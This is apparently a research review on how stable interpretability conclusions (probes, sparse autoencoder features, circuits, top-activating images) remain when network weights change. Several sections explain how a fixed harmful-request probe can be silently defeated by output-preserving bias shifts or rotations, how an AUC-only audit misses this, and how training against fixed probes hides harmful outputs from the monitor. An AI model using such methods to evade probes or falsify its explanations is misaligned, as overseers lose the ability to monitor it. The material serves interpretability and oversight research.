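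Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking a synthetic picture against the photographs that most activate the neuron. Their manipulation is designed to preserve activations on ordinary images, so those photographs should still show the original concept. They compared the top 100 photographs before and after manipulation. The two lists shared about 91 images for a feature of CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger vision model, and about 72 for the wolf spider neuron (Jaccard similarities of 0.84 and 0.56).

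The number of photographs one looks at matters. A Dalmatian ranked first for the wolf spider neuron, but no other Dalmatian appeared in the top 100, so someone who looked only at the top image would have been misled. In some of the other experiments, even the top nine images changed substantially, although a broader sample often revealed the original concept.

The check can also fail if the dataset contains few examples of what the neuron detects, and it offers little protection against methods such as ProxPulse that change the photographs too. A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation either, because synthetic pictures and photographs of the same class activated largely different units through most of the unmodified Inception-V1.

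## How stable are probes and learned features when weights change?

Researchers fit probes and sparse autoencoders to the activations of a trained network. If the network's weights later change, researchers can keep the old probe or fit a new one to the new activations. The old probe may fail even if a new one would work perfectly, so how much weight change a conclusion can withstand depends on whether it is about the old probe or a new one.

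### Three conclusions from one probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a separate weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. If such a probe detects harmful requests in a language model, one could conclude that this particular probe detects them, that some linear probe can detect them, or that the model uses the probe's direction to produce its response.

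The radius for "some linear probe works" is at least as large as the radius for "this probe works". If a weight change leaves no linear probe that reaches 90% accuracy on a set of examples, for instance, the old probe doesn't reach it either. But a weight change can defeat the old probe while leaving the concept readable by another linear probe.

A probe can keep working after the model stops using the direction it reads. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, that are always equal, and its output is u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ with u = (1, 0). The output depends only on a₁. Changing u to (0, 1) leaves every output the same but makes it depend only on a₂. This change has length √2, so the radius for "the network uses a₁" is at most about 1.41. The activations don't change, so a probe that reads a₁ works as well as before.

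### Shifting activations past a fixed probe

A small derivation, which does not come from the literature, shows how easily a fixed probe can fail. Let a layer compute the activations h = Wx + b, and let the probe's score be v·h − c, where v has length 1. The probe reports the concept when the score is positive, and the score is the example's distance from the boundary. Subtracting d·v from the layer's bias b lowers every score by exactly d. If the next layer computes Ah + e, adding d·Av to its bias e cancels the shift:

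A(h − d·v) + (e + d·Av) = Ah + e

Everything after that point stays the same for every possible input.

Suppose five positive examples have scores of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Lowering every score by 1.3 changes these to −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, so the probe misclassifies the three that fall below zero. Negative examples move further from the boundary and stay correctly classified. A refitted probe can lower its threshold by 1.3, which restores the original scores and corrects the three errors.

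The conclusion "this probe recognises most of the positive examples" becomes false at d = 1.2, when the third score reaches zero. The two bias changes together have length d√(1 + ‖Av‖²), so if ‖Av‖ is 1, the radius with outputs fixed is at most about 1.70. If the outputs may change, changing the first bias alone is enough, and the radius is at most 1.2.

A shift of this kind, however large, cannot overturn the conclusion that some linear probe works. The same holds for any reversible combination of shifting, stretching and rotating the activations, because a new linear probe can undo it. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) find that among families of simple probes that score examples with a fixed, finite list of functions, only polynomials up to a given degree have this property. Linear probes are the simplest useful case.

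Whether an auditor notices such a change also depends on the metric. Many studies report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lowering every score by 1.3 does not change the AUC, because the examples keep their order. An auditor who checks only the AUC would not notice that the probe now misses three of the five positive examples.

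### Normalisation and rotation

In most language models the cancellation is only approximate. A transformer passes a running sum of its layers' outputs, called the residual stream, from layer to layer and normalises it before each block of computation. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the activations by the square root of their mean square. A constant shift changes this divisor by a different factor for each input, so no constant correction in the next layer can cancel the shift exactly. Every later layer also takes the stream as input, so each needs its own correction.

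The error can be tiny. If an activation vector has length 100 and a component of 2 along the probe's direction, a shift of 1.3 against that direction changes the vector's length by less than 0.02%.

Rotating the activations avoids the problem, because rotation does not change their length. *QuaRot* (2024), which describes a method for compressing language models, relies on a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that rotating the activations between blocks and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. This requires first moving any scaling in the normalisation step into the neighbouring weights. *ARO* (2026) adds that the word embeddings, every layer and the output layer must all share the same rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite models that use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, in the RMSNorm form.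 *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which studies how to tell whether one model derives from another, points out that such rotations can generally go undetected because they preserve outputs.

These four papers don't study probes, but their result bounds the radius. Rotating the stream by an angle θ within one plane moves the weights by 2 sin(θ/2) times the length of their components in that plane. If the weights are spread evenly over a stream of 4,096 dimensions, those components make up √(2/4096), or 2.2%, of the weights' total length. A 90° rotation therefore moves the weights by about 3.1% of their length. The old probe then reads whatever was along the other direction in the plane. If that direction contains nothing about the concept, the old probe does no better than guessing, but a refitted probe works as well as before. Real weights are not spread perfectly evenly,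 so 3.1% is a rough figure.

### Probes carried over to later models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes still work after a model goes through ordinary further training. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which have only learned to predict text. He then applied the probes unchanged to the developer's own instruction-tuned chat version of each model and to a "distilled" version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1.

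The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The table gives AUCs on kinds of prompt that were not in the probe's training data. The angle is how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: old probe / refitted / angle | Chat: old probe / refitted / angle |
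|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 / 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 / 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 / 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 / 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 / 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 / 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 / 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 / 17.1° |

The old probe's score never fell by more than 0.011 and was at most 0.033 below that of a refitted probe. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

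The old probes lost less separation than the angles would suggest. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds of equal spread, rotating the direction by θ would leave the old probe with a share cos θ of the separation between them. For the distilled models that would be 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect the probe's output. By the same formula, reducing an AUC from 0.9 to 0.7 takes a rotation of about 66°. Under the even-spread assumption, a deliberate rotation of that size would move the weights by roughly 2.4% of their length. The old probes' success in ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out a small weight change that would overturn their results.

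The probe's default threshold held up less well. On OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. A shift along the probe's direction could explain this, since it would move scores without reordering them, but Tsatsos did not test that explanation. Resetting only the probe's threshold would be a low-effort compromise between keeping the old probe and fitting a new one.

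The AUCs also don't prove that the probes detect harmfulness itself. A text-only classifier reached 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes, but on OR-Bench the probes beat it by only 0.03 to 0.20.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed probes performed much worse in one of two models after fine-tuning on invented documents. The documents described an AI with an unusual trait, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. The probes were trained on the original models to recognise true statements, and had an AUC of 0.84 at telling statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. After fine-tuning, this fell to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B but only to 0.82 for Llama-3.3-70B.

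The models' answers had changed too. Both still gave real things a higher probability of being real than fictional ones, but the gap fell from 85 to 39 percentage points for Qwen and from 87 to 50 for Llama. Qwen gave Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The probe's lower score may therefore partly reflect an actual change in how the model represents these things. A strict behaviour budget would have excluded both models, so neither result shows that a conclusion flipped while behaviour stayed the same. Llama's probe barely changed although its answers changed a lot, so a stable probe doesn't guarantee stable behaviour.

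### How fast representations drift

A model's behaviour can change long before a concept becomes unreadable in its internal representations. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. In their internal representations, however, a deleted rule remained equivalent to the permitted alternatives until after orders of magnitude more training. A linear probe gave the same result.

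The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Halving it doubled the time until behaviour changed but quadrupled the time until the representations did. Luo and colleagues explain this by noting that a consistent push moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, whereas random noise moves them a distance proportional to the square root of that number. They conclude that the representations decay because noise slowly accumulates in the weights. When they removed the steady push against the deleted rules but kept the noise, the representations decayed on the same schedule.

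A model trained on English and French text behaved similarly. When it was fine-tuned on English alone, its French output stopped well before step 100, but its internal representation of French showed the first signs of loss only after that.

Unlike most of the manipulation studies, this one tracks the distance between the original and current weights as a share of the original weights' length. In the grammar experiments, that distance kept growing long after the output had settled, and someone who checked behaviour only on the fine-tuning data would have seen little change during that time. On sequences where deleted rules appeared earlier in the text, the model's predictions got worse at about the same time as its representations did. A behaviour budget should therefore also include data from before the fine-tuning.

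### Training against a probe

The closest experiment to a deliberate attack on a fixed probe comes from work on making models safer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to move their activations to the harmless side of a probe's boundary. The training objective also penalised changes in the models' outputs on ordinary instructions, much as a behaviour budget would.

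When the researchers kept the probes fixed, training stopped the probes from flagging any output as harmful, but the models still answered harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, an automated measure of harmful compliance, stayed above 0.40. The conclusion "this probe detects harmful output" therefore no longer held. Updating the probes after every training step did reduce harmful answers.

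The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models they had trained with updated probes. The new probes reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. For dishonesty, which the researchers tested in a third model, the new probes reached 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. Both concepts remained readable, at least in labelled text from the same source as the probes' training data. However, the researchers did not train the models to make the concepts unreadable to every possible probe, so these results do not show that the conclusion "some linear probe works" has a large radius.

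A probe can also detect a concept that the model doesn't use. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.9997. But pushing activations along the probe's direction gave no reliable evidence that this direction influenced the answers. Pushes strong enough to have a measurable effect also made the text less fluent.

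Zolfaghari's control experiment used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix. LoRA left a trace that probes could detect with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the training data contained. A probe that separates an honest model from a dishonest one may therefore be partly detecting the fine-tuning itself.

### Sparse autoencoder features after fine-tuning

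Like a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be kept or refitted after the weights change, but its thousands of features can each change separately. A feature is active when its score exceeds a threshold. For the conclusion "the 'strategic manipulation' feature was active in this message", the margin is how far the score was above the threshold. Shifting the activations against the feature's direction, as in the probe example, can turn the feature off without changing the network's output.

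Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how much features change in practice. He fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model with 26 layers, on four tasks and applied the original model's autoencoder to each copy. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and between their lists of feature values, where 1 means the same direction.

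| Task (training examples) | Layer 7: activations / features | Layer 22: activations / features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (2,000) | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Mathematics (2,000) | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (2,000) | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool use (50) | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the features show a divergence that is not visible in the raw activations. Some of this contrast comes from the cosine scale, though. A cosine of 0.960 is an angle of 16°, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. Tsatsos also notes that a few very large coordinates can dominate a raw cosine, which would mask changes in the others. Still, even 50 examples of tool use noticeably changed the features in the later layer.

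The changes may be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of the autoencoder's features. Conclusions about features outside that subset could be quite safe, but conclusions about features related to the new training might not be.

How well a base model's autoencoder works on the chat version depends on the model. Tsatsos describes a 2024 study in which Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with an autoencoder's approximation and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained. For Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder approximated the chat model's activations poorly.

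According to Tsatsos, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that base-model autoencoders reconstructed chat-model activations 7% to 8% worse in three model families. The old features remained relevant but fired in different patterns. Galichin and colleagues recommend monitoring how existing features drift instead of looking only for new ones.

A feature's label can become wrong even when the autoencoder still approximates the activations well, because the feature may start responding to inputs other than those the label was based on. Chopra used labels written for the original model to describe what fine-tuning had changed, which assumes that those labels still fit. A direct test would be to write new labels from the tuned model's activations and count how many differ from the originals.

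Refitting the autoencoder may not solve this. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models through five generations, with each generation trained on text written by the previous one. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same amount of real text. The original autoencoders became steadily less accurate on the models trained on synthetic text. Fine-tuning the autoencoders largely restored their accuracy.

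In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, individual features did not recover. Probes that used every feature worked about as well as in the comparison models, but probes limited to the one or few best features still did worse. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found no consistent loss of this kind after they adapted the autoencoder. They trained each series of models only once, so the difference between Pythia and Gemma could be partly due to chance.

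Gupte and colleagues use a simplified, linear autoencoder to explain how this can happen. Rotating its features among themselves leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because the features still span the same space. Suppose one feature tracks whether a text is in French and another, independent of it and equally variable, tracks whether it is about food. After a 45° rotation, each new feature mixes the two equally and has a correlation of only 0.71 with French. A probe that uses both can still identify French perfectly, but neither old label fits either new feature. Real sparse autoencoders limit such mixing by penalising the number of active features, so the argument shows only that it is possible.

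Most of these models would fail a strict behaviour budget. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times that of the comparison model. For Gemma the ratio was 1.46. The experiments show what happens to features when training changes a model substantially, but they don't measure how small a change would be enough to have the same effect.

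### When only the input changes

Probes and features can also fail without any change to the weights. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested a probe trained on activations under one prompt. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 under that prompt but 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt to the task. Padding of the same length had a similar effect, so prompt length may have caused much of the failure. In Zolfaghari's experiment, rewording the questions reduced the probe's AUC to near chance. A probe's failure can therefore be attributed to a weight change only if the prompts are the same.

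Two attacks on concept activation vectors also fall outside the definition of an overturning radius, because they change the data behind the explanation rather than the model. These vectors are directions found by separating examples of a concept from other examples. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which moving along the direction raises the model's score for that class. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) altered the concept images to distort the TCAV score, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) attacked it through the choice of non-concept examples.

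One study of rewording suggests a way to predict which features a weight change would overturn. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase, using autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the share of rarely used features that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128. The autoencoder's reconstructions became more accurate as k rose, so choosing k for accuracy alone makes these features less reliable.

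Features closest to the selection cut-off were the most likely to drop out after paraphrasing. In the closest group, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the furthest group. Selection depends only on the scores, so distance from the cut-off should also help predict which features drop out when a weight change shifts the activations. Researchers could test this by recording each feature's distance before fine-tuning and checking which features drop out afterwards.

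## How stable are circuits when weights change?

Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring every candidate part of a network and keeping the parts with the highest scores, so a small weight change can remove a part near the cut-off. The active features of a top-k autoencoder depend on a cut-off in the same way. In image classifiers, fine-tuning designed to change these scores has reordered them with little loss of accuracy. In language models, the evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, retraining and compression, and it is hard to interpret because repeated analyses of the same weights can give quite different circuits.

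### From scores to a circuit

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each word separately) and whose edges carry one node's output to a later node.

To score an edge, researchers run the model on the prompt and on an altered version with a different name. They replace the signal on that edge with its value from the altered run and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes. Testing every edge this way is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between the two signals by a gradient. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

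According to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), researchers usually then average each edge's score over a dataset and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its values from the altered prompt.

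"This edge is in the circuit" is therefore a threshold conclusion. If the circuit keeps the k highest-scoring edges, the margin of an included edge is its score minus the highest score among the excluded edges. The invented scores below are for a circuit that keeps three of five edges.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.10 | A, B, C |
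| After | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.395 | 0.405 | 0.10 | A, B, D |

Edge C has a margin of 0.02, so moving two scores by 0.015 each is enough for D to replace it. As with a neuron's top images, an edge can drop out only if some score moves by at least half the edge's margin. That is 0.01 for C and 0.255 for A, which has a margin of 0.51.

This change looks larger by one common measure than by another. The Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, is 2/4, or 0.5. Kendall's rank correlation is still 0.8, because only one of the ten pairs of edges has switched order.

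The conclusion "the circuit consists of exactly these edges" fails if a weight change adds or removes even one edge. If 10,000 edges had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores would be 0.0001 apart, and almost any weight change could alter the list. Where the scores change smoothly with the weights, the first-order formula r ≈ m ÷ ‖Pa‖ applies, with the gap between two edges' scores as the margin m.

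### An attack on vision circuits

Nanfack and colleagues attacked vision circuits that each explain one channel of an image classifier. These circuits are made of kernels, small grids of weights that connect a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. To score a kernel, they multiply each of its weights by the rate at which the studied channel's activation changes with that weight, then average the absolute values. Structured pruning sets the lowest-scoring kernels to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit.

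These circuits largely withstood ProxPulse, the fine-tuning method that changed both synthetic and natural pictures. In the AlexNet circuits shown, at least half of the strongest channels in each earlier layer remained after the manipulation. The kernel scores for ten randomly chosen channels also kept much the same order. When the researchers pruned the manipulated network to 30% of its weights, one channel's synthetic picture looked like the original again. Pruning had removed the small modification that produced the false picture, so it may be a useful way to check for this kind of manipulation.

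A second method, CircuitBreaker, targets the scores directly. It penalises the network when the kernels that originally ranked highest still outrank the others, and other loss terms preserve the studied channel's picture and the network's predictions. The published paper reports that attribution correlation fell from near-perfect to about 0.6, while the studied channel kept its function.

The attribution correlation compares the order of the kernel scores before and after the attack. With Kendall's measure, which the 2024 preprint uses, 0.6 means that 80% of kernel pairs kept their order. The correlation does not measure how much of the circuit survived. Reshuffling only the lowest-scoring kernels would reduce it without changing the circuit, while in the five-edge example a third of the circuit was lost even though the correlation was 0.8.

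The researchers tested the channel's function by correlating its activations in the pruned network with those in the full network. The manipulated circuits did about as well as the originals as long as they kept more than half of the weights. The circuits shown in the paper kept 60%, so they are much less selective than language-model circuits that keep 5% of the edges.

In the preprint, attacking 30 circuits at once in AlexNet's fourth layer produced a correlation of about 0.6 and lowered accuracy from 56.52% to 55.83%. One of the two circuits shown from this attack barely changed. Attacking one circuit at a time changed the order of the scores more, and the circuits shown from those attacks shared few of their strongest channels with the originals.

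The ProxPulse result serves as a control, because it suggests that fine-tuning a network to deceive does not by itself scramble the kernel scores. The preprint doesn't report how far CircuitBreaker moved the weights.

### How much circuits vary when the weights stay the same

Discovered circuits can change a great deal without any change to the weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated circuit discovery on three small language models and three tasks. They randomly resampled each dataset 100 times, and in other runs they reworded the prompts or changed the discovery method's settings.

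*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) kept the model and prompt fixed, calculated one graph of how features influence one another, and pruned it with nine combinations of thresholds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits from EAP-IG with circuits from relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more reassuring result when it repeated circuit discovery with three random seeds and different subsets of the data.

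| What changed | Source | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Random resample of the prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.56 |
| Wording of the prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Pruning thresholds | Parekh | 0.33 to 0.35 |
| Scoring method | Li and Subramani | 0.23 |
| Seed and data subset | *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | 0.80 to 1.00 |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.33 means they share about half. Parekh chose his thresholds so that no setting's circuit would contain another's, which probably lowered the overlap.

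Changing the settings sometimes produced circuits with almost no edges in common. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit from one setting had a Jaccard index of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. The two circuits had nine and six edges, so they must have shared just one. However, the nine-edge circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so it was already a poor explanation of the model. Some of the instability may therefore reflect circuits that are too small to do the task. Instability would also be expected if several different circuits can explain the same behaviour.

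Much of the variation comes from the scores themselves. Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If it equalled the mean for edge C in the example above, averaging over 100 prompts would leave a standard error of 0.041, twice the edge's margin. Reducing that error to a tenth of the margin would take about 42,000 prompts.

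This variation limits how small an effect a study of weight changes can detect. Suppose two samples of prompts give circuits with an overlap of 0.56 on the same weights. If someone then fine-tunes the model, uses a new sample of prompts and finds an overlap of 0.5, most of the difference between the original and new circuits could be due to the prompts. With the same prompts and settings before and after, any difference comes from the weights. But if an edge that drops out had a margin smaller than its standard error, the original analysis had not firmly established that it belonged in the circuit.

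More prompts lower the noise floor, but they don't protect against a deliberate weight change, which can shift the average score. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

A circuit's strongest edges are much more reliable than its exact list of edges. When Parekh pruned with 25 combinations of thresholds, the edges that survived all 25 had, on average, about 70 times the influence of those that survived only one. With nine combinations, the edges common to every circuit accounted for 81% of the total influence in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B.

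### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It studies anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits before and after instruction tuning shared 64% to 66% of their edges when each contained the top 5% of edges. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66% to 71%. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching from a low anchor to a high one.

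*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) tracked circuits in Pythia-1.4B during fine-tuning on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks. Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes, and both changed less as training went on. The gap between edges and nodes is partly expected, since a node can stay in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. The fine-tuning also made the model much better at these tasks, so this weight change would fall outside a strict behaviour budget.

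Even a stable list of nodes may not reveal much about a task. Using EAP-IG to identify circuits, Li and Subramani found that disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

The number of parts two circuits share can also be misleading if the circuits are large. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer chemistry questions. They repeated the search after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

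| | Heads in circuit | Share of original heads kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 296 | about 68% | 51% |

The last column is a new calculation. The model has 576 heads, so a random set of 265 would include about 46% of the original circuit. The supervised model's circuit overlapped with the original barely more than that. To attribute the low overlap to fine-tuning, we would need to know how much the circuits found by two searches on the original weights overlap.

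The reinforcement-learning model's circuit changed less than the supervised model's, but its outputs moved further from the original model's. A behaviour budget based on output distance could therefore allow the supervised model, whose circuit changed more, and rule out the reinforcement-learning model.

### Whether a changed list means a changed mechanism

Edge overlap is a weak guide to whether two circuits work alike. Rai and colleagues built different versions of the same task, for example by adding a third person to IOI, and found a circuit for each version. They then paired the versions and tested whether each circuit remained faithful on the other version's prompts. Both circuits remained faithful in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The median edge overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and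 0.45 when neither did.

The anchoring circuits show the same problem after a weight change. For high anchors, a circuit from the base model often worked nearly as well in the instruction-tuned version, and vice versa. For low anchors, replacing Qwen2.5-7B's own circuit with the one from its instruction-tuned version cut faithfulness from 0.917 to 0.291, although the two circuits shared about two thirds of their edges.

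Conversely, the parts can change while the mechanism stays much the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes attention heads joining and leaving the IOI circuit during training, so its tests check whether the model still follows the same steps, such as suppressing the repeated name and copying the other one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous word appeared at roughly similar points in training across Pythia-14M runs with different random starting weights.

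A damaged circuit can also recover. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a model that lost its ability to do IOI after fine-tuning on corrupted data. Further fine-tuning on the original data restored both its performance and a circuit similar to the original.

A circuit's mechanism can also change while its components stay the same. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons and left all 26 heads of its IOI circuit in place. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, because the heads that normally copy the right name now favoured the wrong one. One of them gave 60% of its attention to the wrong name and 12% to the right one.

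Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that the removed neurons had supplied information the heads need to find the right name. They contradict themselves about which neurons they removed, describing those with the smallest weights in their methods but those with the largest in their explanation. The reversal is still clear from the measurements. No reasonable behaviour budget would allow such a large fall in accuracy, but the example shows why it is not enough to check that a circuit's heads are still present.

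Testing whether the old circuit is still faithful in the new model is more informative than comparing lists, but it can also be misleading. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size from four automated methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers. One reason is that replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it.

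### The missing worst-case test for language models

No published study appears to have searched for the smallest weight change that alters a language model's circuit while preserving the model's behaviour. The closest studies search for worst cases among inputs or among ways of disabling parts of the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* searches for prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The published circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for completing Python documentation failed to match the full model even on ordinary prompts from those tasks.

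*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into components and tests which combinations of them can be disabled without changing the output. It warns that choosing the worst combination separately for each input makes the test too strict. Inactive components each contribute a little noise, and an attacker could disable only those whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up. The paper favours combinations that cause errors on many inputs. A weight change fits this approach more naturally, because the same change applies to every input.

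CircuitBreaker's ranking penalty could in principle work with a language model's edge scores, because EAP calculates them from activations and gradients, which depend on the weights. Adding a penalty on weight distance would then give an upper bound on the overturning radius.

A short calculation, not taken from the literature, gives an upper bound on the weight change that one kind of conclusion can withstand. Two heads in the same layer of GPT-2 can swap all their weights without changing the model's output, just as two neurons in a hidden layer can. If one head belongs to the circuit and the other doesn't, the swap overturns a conclusion such as "head 9 in layer 9 is part of the IOI circuit". Each head has about 197,000 of the model's 117 million weights. If the weights are unrelated and similar in size, the swap changes the model's weight vector by about 8% of its length. A much smaller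 change could also be enough to overturn the conclusion. The conclusion that some head in that layer copies the name would still hold after the swap, because the swap only changes which number each head has.

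## Can it be proved that no small weight change overturns a conclusion?

Researchers have proved this for gradient maps from small networks trained specially to make the proof possible. For larger networks, the known bounds are very small or rest on estimates. Existing certificates for circuits cover changes to data or inputs, not to weights.

Failing to find a small weight change that overturns a conclusion does not prove that none exists. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network to detect pneumonia in small chest X-rays. Their attacks mostly failed to move the network's gradient maps into a corner of the image, but the researchers could not prove that every attack would fail.

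Failing to prove that a conclusion is robust doesn't show that it is fragile. If an attack overturns a conclusion with a weight change of size 0.5, and a certificate proves that no change smaller than 0.01 can overturn it, the smallest change that does could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5.

### The smallest change that alters a prediction

Evans and Tanner prove two theorems about predictions. The first gives the smallest change to a single layer that produces a required output. Let z be the activations entering the layer and d the change needed in its output. The weight from input j to output i then changes by dᵢzⱼ/‖z‖², and the whole change has length ‖d‖/‖z‖.

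For example, suppose a one-layer network has input z = (3, 4) and weights (1, 0.5) for class A and (0.4, 0.7) for class B (invented numbers). The scores are 5 and 4, so A leads by 1. The smallest weight change that ties them lowers A's score by 0.5 and raises B's by 0.5, giving weights of (0.94, 0.42) and (0.46, 0.78). Both scores are then 4.5, and the weights have moved a distance of 0.141.

If other layers follow, finding d means working backwards from the required output. The theorem assumes that this is possible near the current values, a condition called local invertibility. ReLU units can violate it, because a unit that outputs zero could have received any negative number. Evans and Tanner's five-layer experiment therefore used LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Pooling, which merges several values into one, also loses information. The method can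 still find a weight change that works in that case, but it may not be the smallest.

Even when the assumption holds, the answer is exact only for the specified output. Many other outputs would also put B ahead of A, and a smaller change to an early layer might produce one of them. A lower bound on the change that flips the prediction has to cover all such outputs.
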